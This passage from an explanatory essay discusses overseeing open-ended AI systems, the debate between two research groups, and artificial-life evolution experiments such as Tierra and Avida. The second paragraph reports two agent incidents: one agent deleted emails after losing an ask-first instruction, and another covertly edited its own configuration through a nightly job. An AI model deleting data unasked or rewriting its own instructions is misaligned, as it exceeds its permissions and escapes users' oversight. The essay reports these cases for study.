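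The learnability condition also helps a supervisor somewhat. In the made-up table, an observer who has seen three artifacts has an error of 1 on the fourth and 3 on the sixth. A supervisor who reviews every artifact therefore only has to predict the next one, while one who approves the system once has to predict further and further ahead. Approvals could expire after a set period or amount of change, but reviewers would then have to keep up with the system, which is difficult if it produces thousands of artifacts a day.

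Sheth and colleagues describe two incidents that illustrate the problem in systems that are only partly open-ended. Both involve OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. One agent's memory filled up, and when the software condensed it, the agent lost an instruction to ask first and began deleting emails. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and its user noticed the change in behaviour two weeks later. The first incident was a memory failure that had little to do with novelty, but the second is a good example of an approved system turning into a different one.

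Hughes and colleagues think open-endedness is worth pursuing despite such risks. They mainly argue that a superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, since it would need to keep discovering things people don't already know. They add that humanity needs such discoveries to manage the risks it faces, much as societies have developed new norms and institutions over generations. They don't estimate how large the benefits or the risks are, so their argument supports research on open-ended systems better than it supports any particular decision to deploy one.

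They also point out that a system stops being open-ended for people once its products are too complex for them to learn from. Keeping people informed is therefore part of achieving open-endedness as well as a safety measure. But the definition only classifies systems and doesn't stop them from producing things people can't learn from.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hughes and colleagues want safety research to proceed alongside research on open-endedness, and say nobody should try to build a powerful open-ended system that has the problems they list. Sheth and colleagues want these problems dealt with before deployment and, in one passage, before further development.

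### Running evolution again

Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing how predictable these systems are by running one for a while, splitting it into copies with different random seeds, and seeing how far the copies diverge. This is a computer version of a thought experiment by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined replaying the history of life and argued that nothing like human intelligence would be likely to evolve again.

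In an early example, Ray's runs with different random seeds all evolved shorter programs but got stuck at different lengths, including 22, 27 and 30 instructions. In longer runs that favoured neither short nor long programs, lengths stayed near 80 and then suddenly jumped to between 400 and 800. The jump came after anywhere from 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, so the type of change was much more predictable than its timing.

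Lenski and colleagues' Avida experiment has the same structure, since all the populations with the full set of rewards began from the same ancestor. Nobody could have predicted which of them would evolve the hardest logic function, but the experimenters could reliably prevent it by removing the rewards for simpler functions.

In 2004, Daniel Wagenaar and Christoph Adami designed an experiment to separate the effects of chance, history and adaptation. They evolved populations in Avida, copied each one several times and let the copies evolve in a new environment. Chance explains differences between copies of the same population, history explains differences between the averages for different populations, and adaptation explains changes they all share.

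Populations moved to a new environment adapted quickly, though their history affected their fitness. History mattered less when the new environment was very different from the old one. Populations soon lost abilities that the new environment didn't reward, and those that had evolved few abilities in the first environment couldn't acquire them in the second. Changing the incentives can therefore steer a population reliably in some respects, but what it can evolve into depends partly on its past.

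Parasites may be the most dependable regularity in open-ended evolution. In Tierra, they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg write that parasites seem inevitable in evolving systems of replicators, both in computer models and in the laboratory. Anyone who builds a world of self-copying programs can therefore expect parasites, though nobody can predict what their code will be.

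Some of this regularity may come from the people who describe the results. Ray was an ecologist and saw ecology in Tierra. He suspected that biologists with other specialities would see patterns familiar from their own fields, and wrote that "what we see is what we know". Measurements such as program length depend less on the observer than labels such as "parasite" or "cheater".

Ray also found settings that consistently controlled the general direction of evolution across a whole world, although they couldn't be used to produce a particular organism. The rule for sharing processor time determined whether selection favoured short or long programs. Programs shrank fastest when mutation affected about one in four individuals per generation. Different kinds of programs coexisted best at one in eight or one in sixteen. At rates above one in four, whole populations often died out.

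All these results come from small programs, and it is unclear how well they apply to AI agents. Parasites may be less of a problem in a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a central program selects which agents reproduce. Repeating the experiments with AI agents would take far longer. Tierra reached its limits within a few hours, while one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks.
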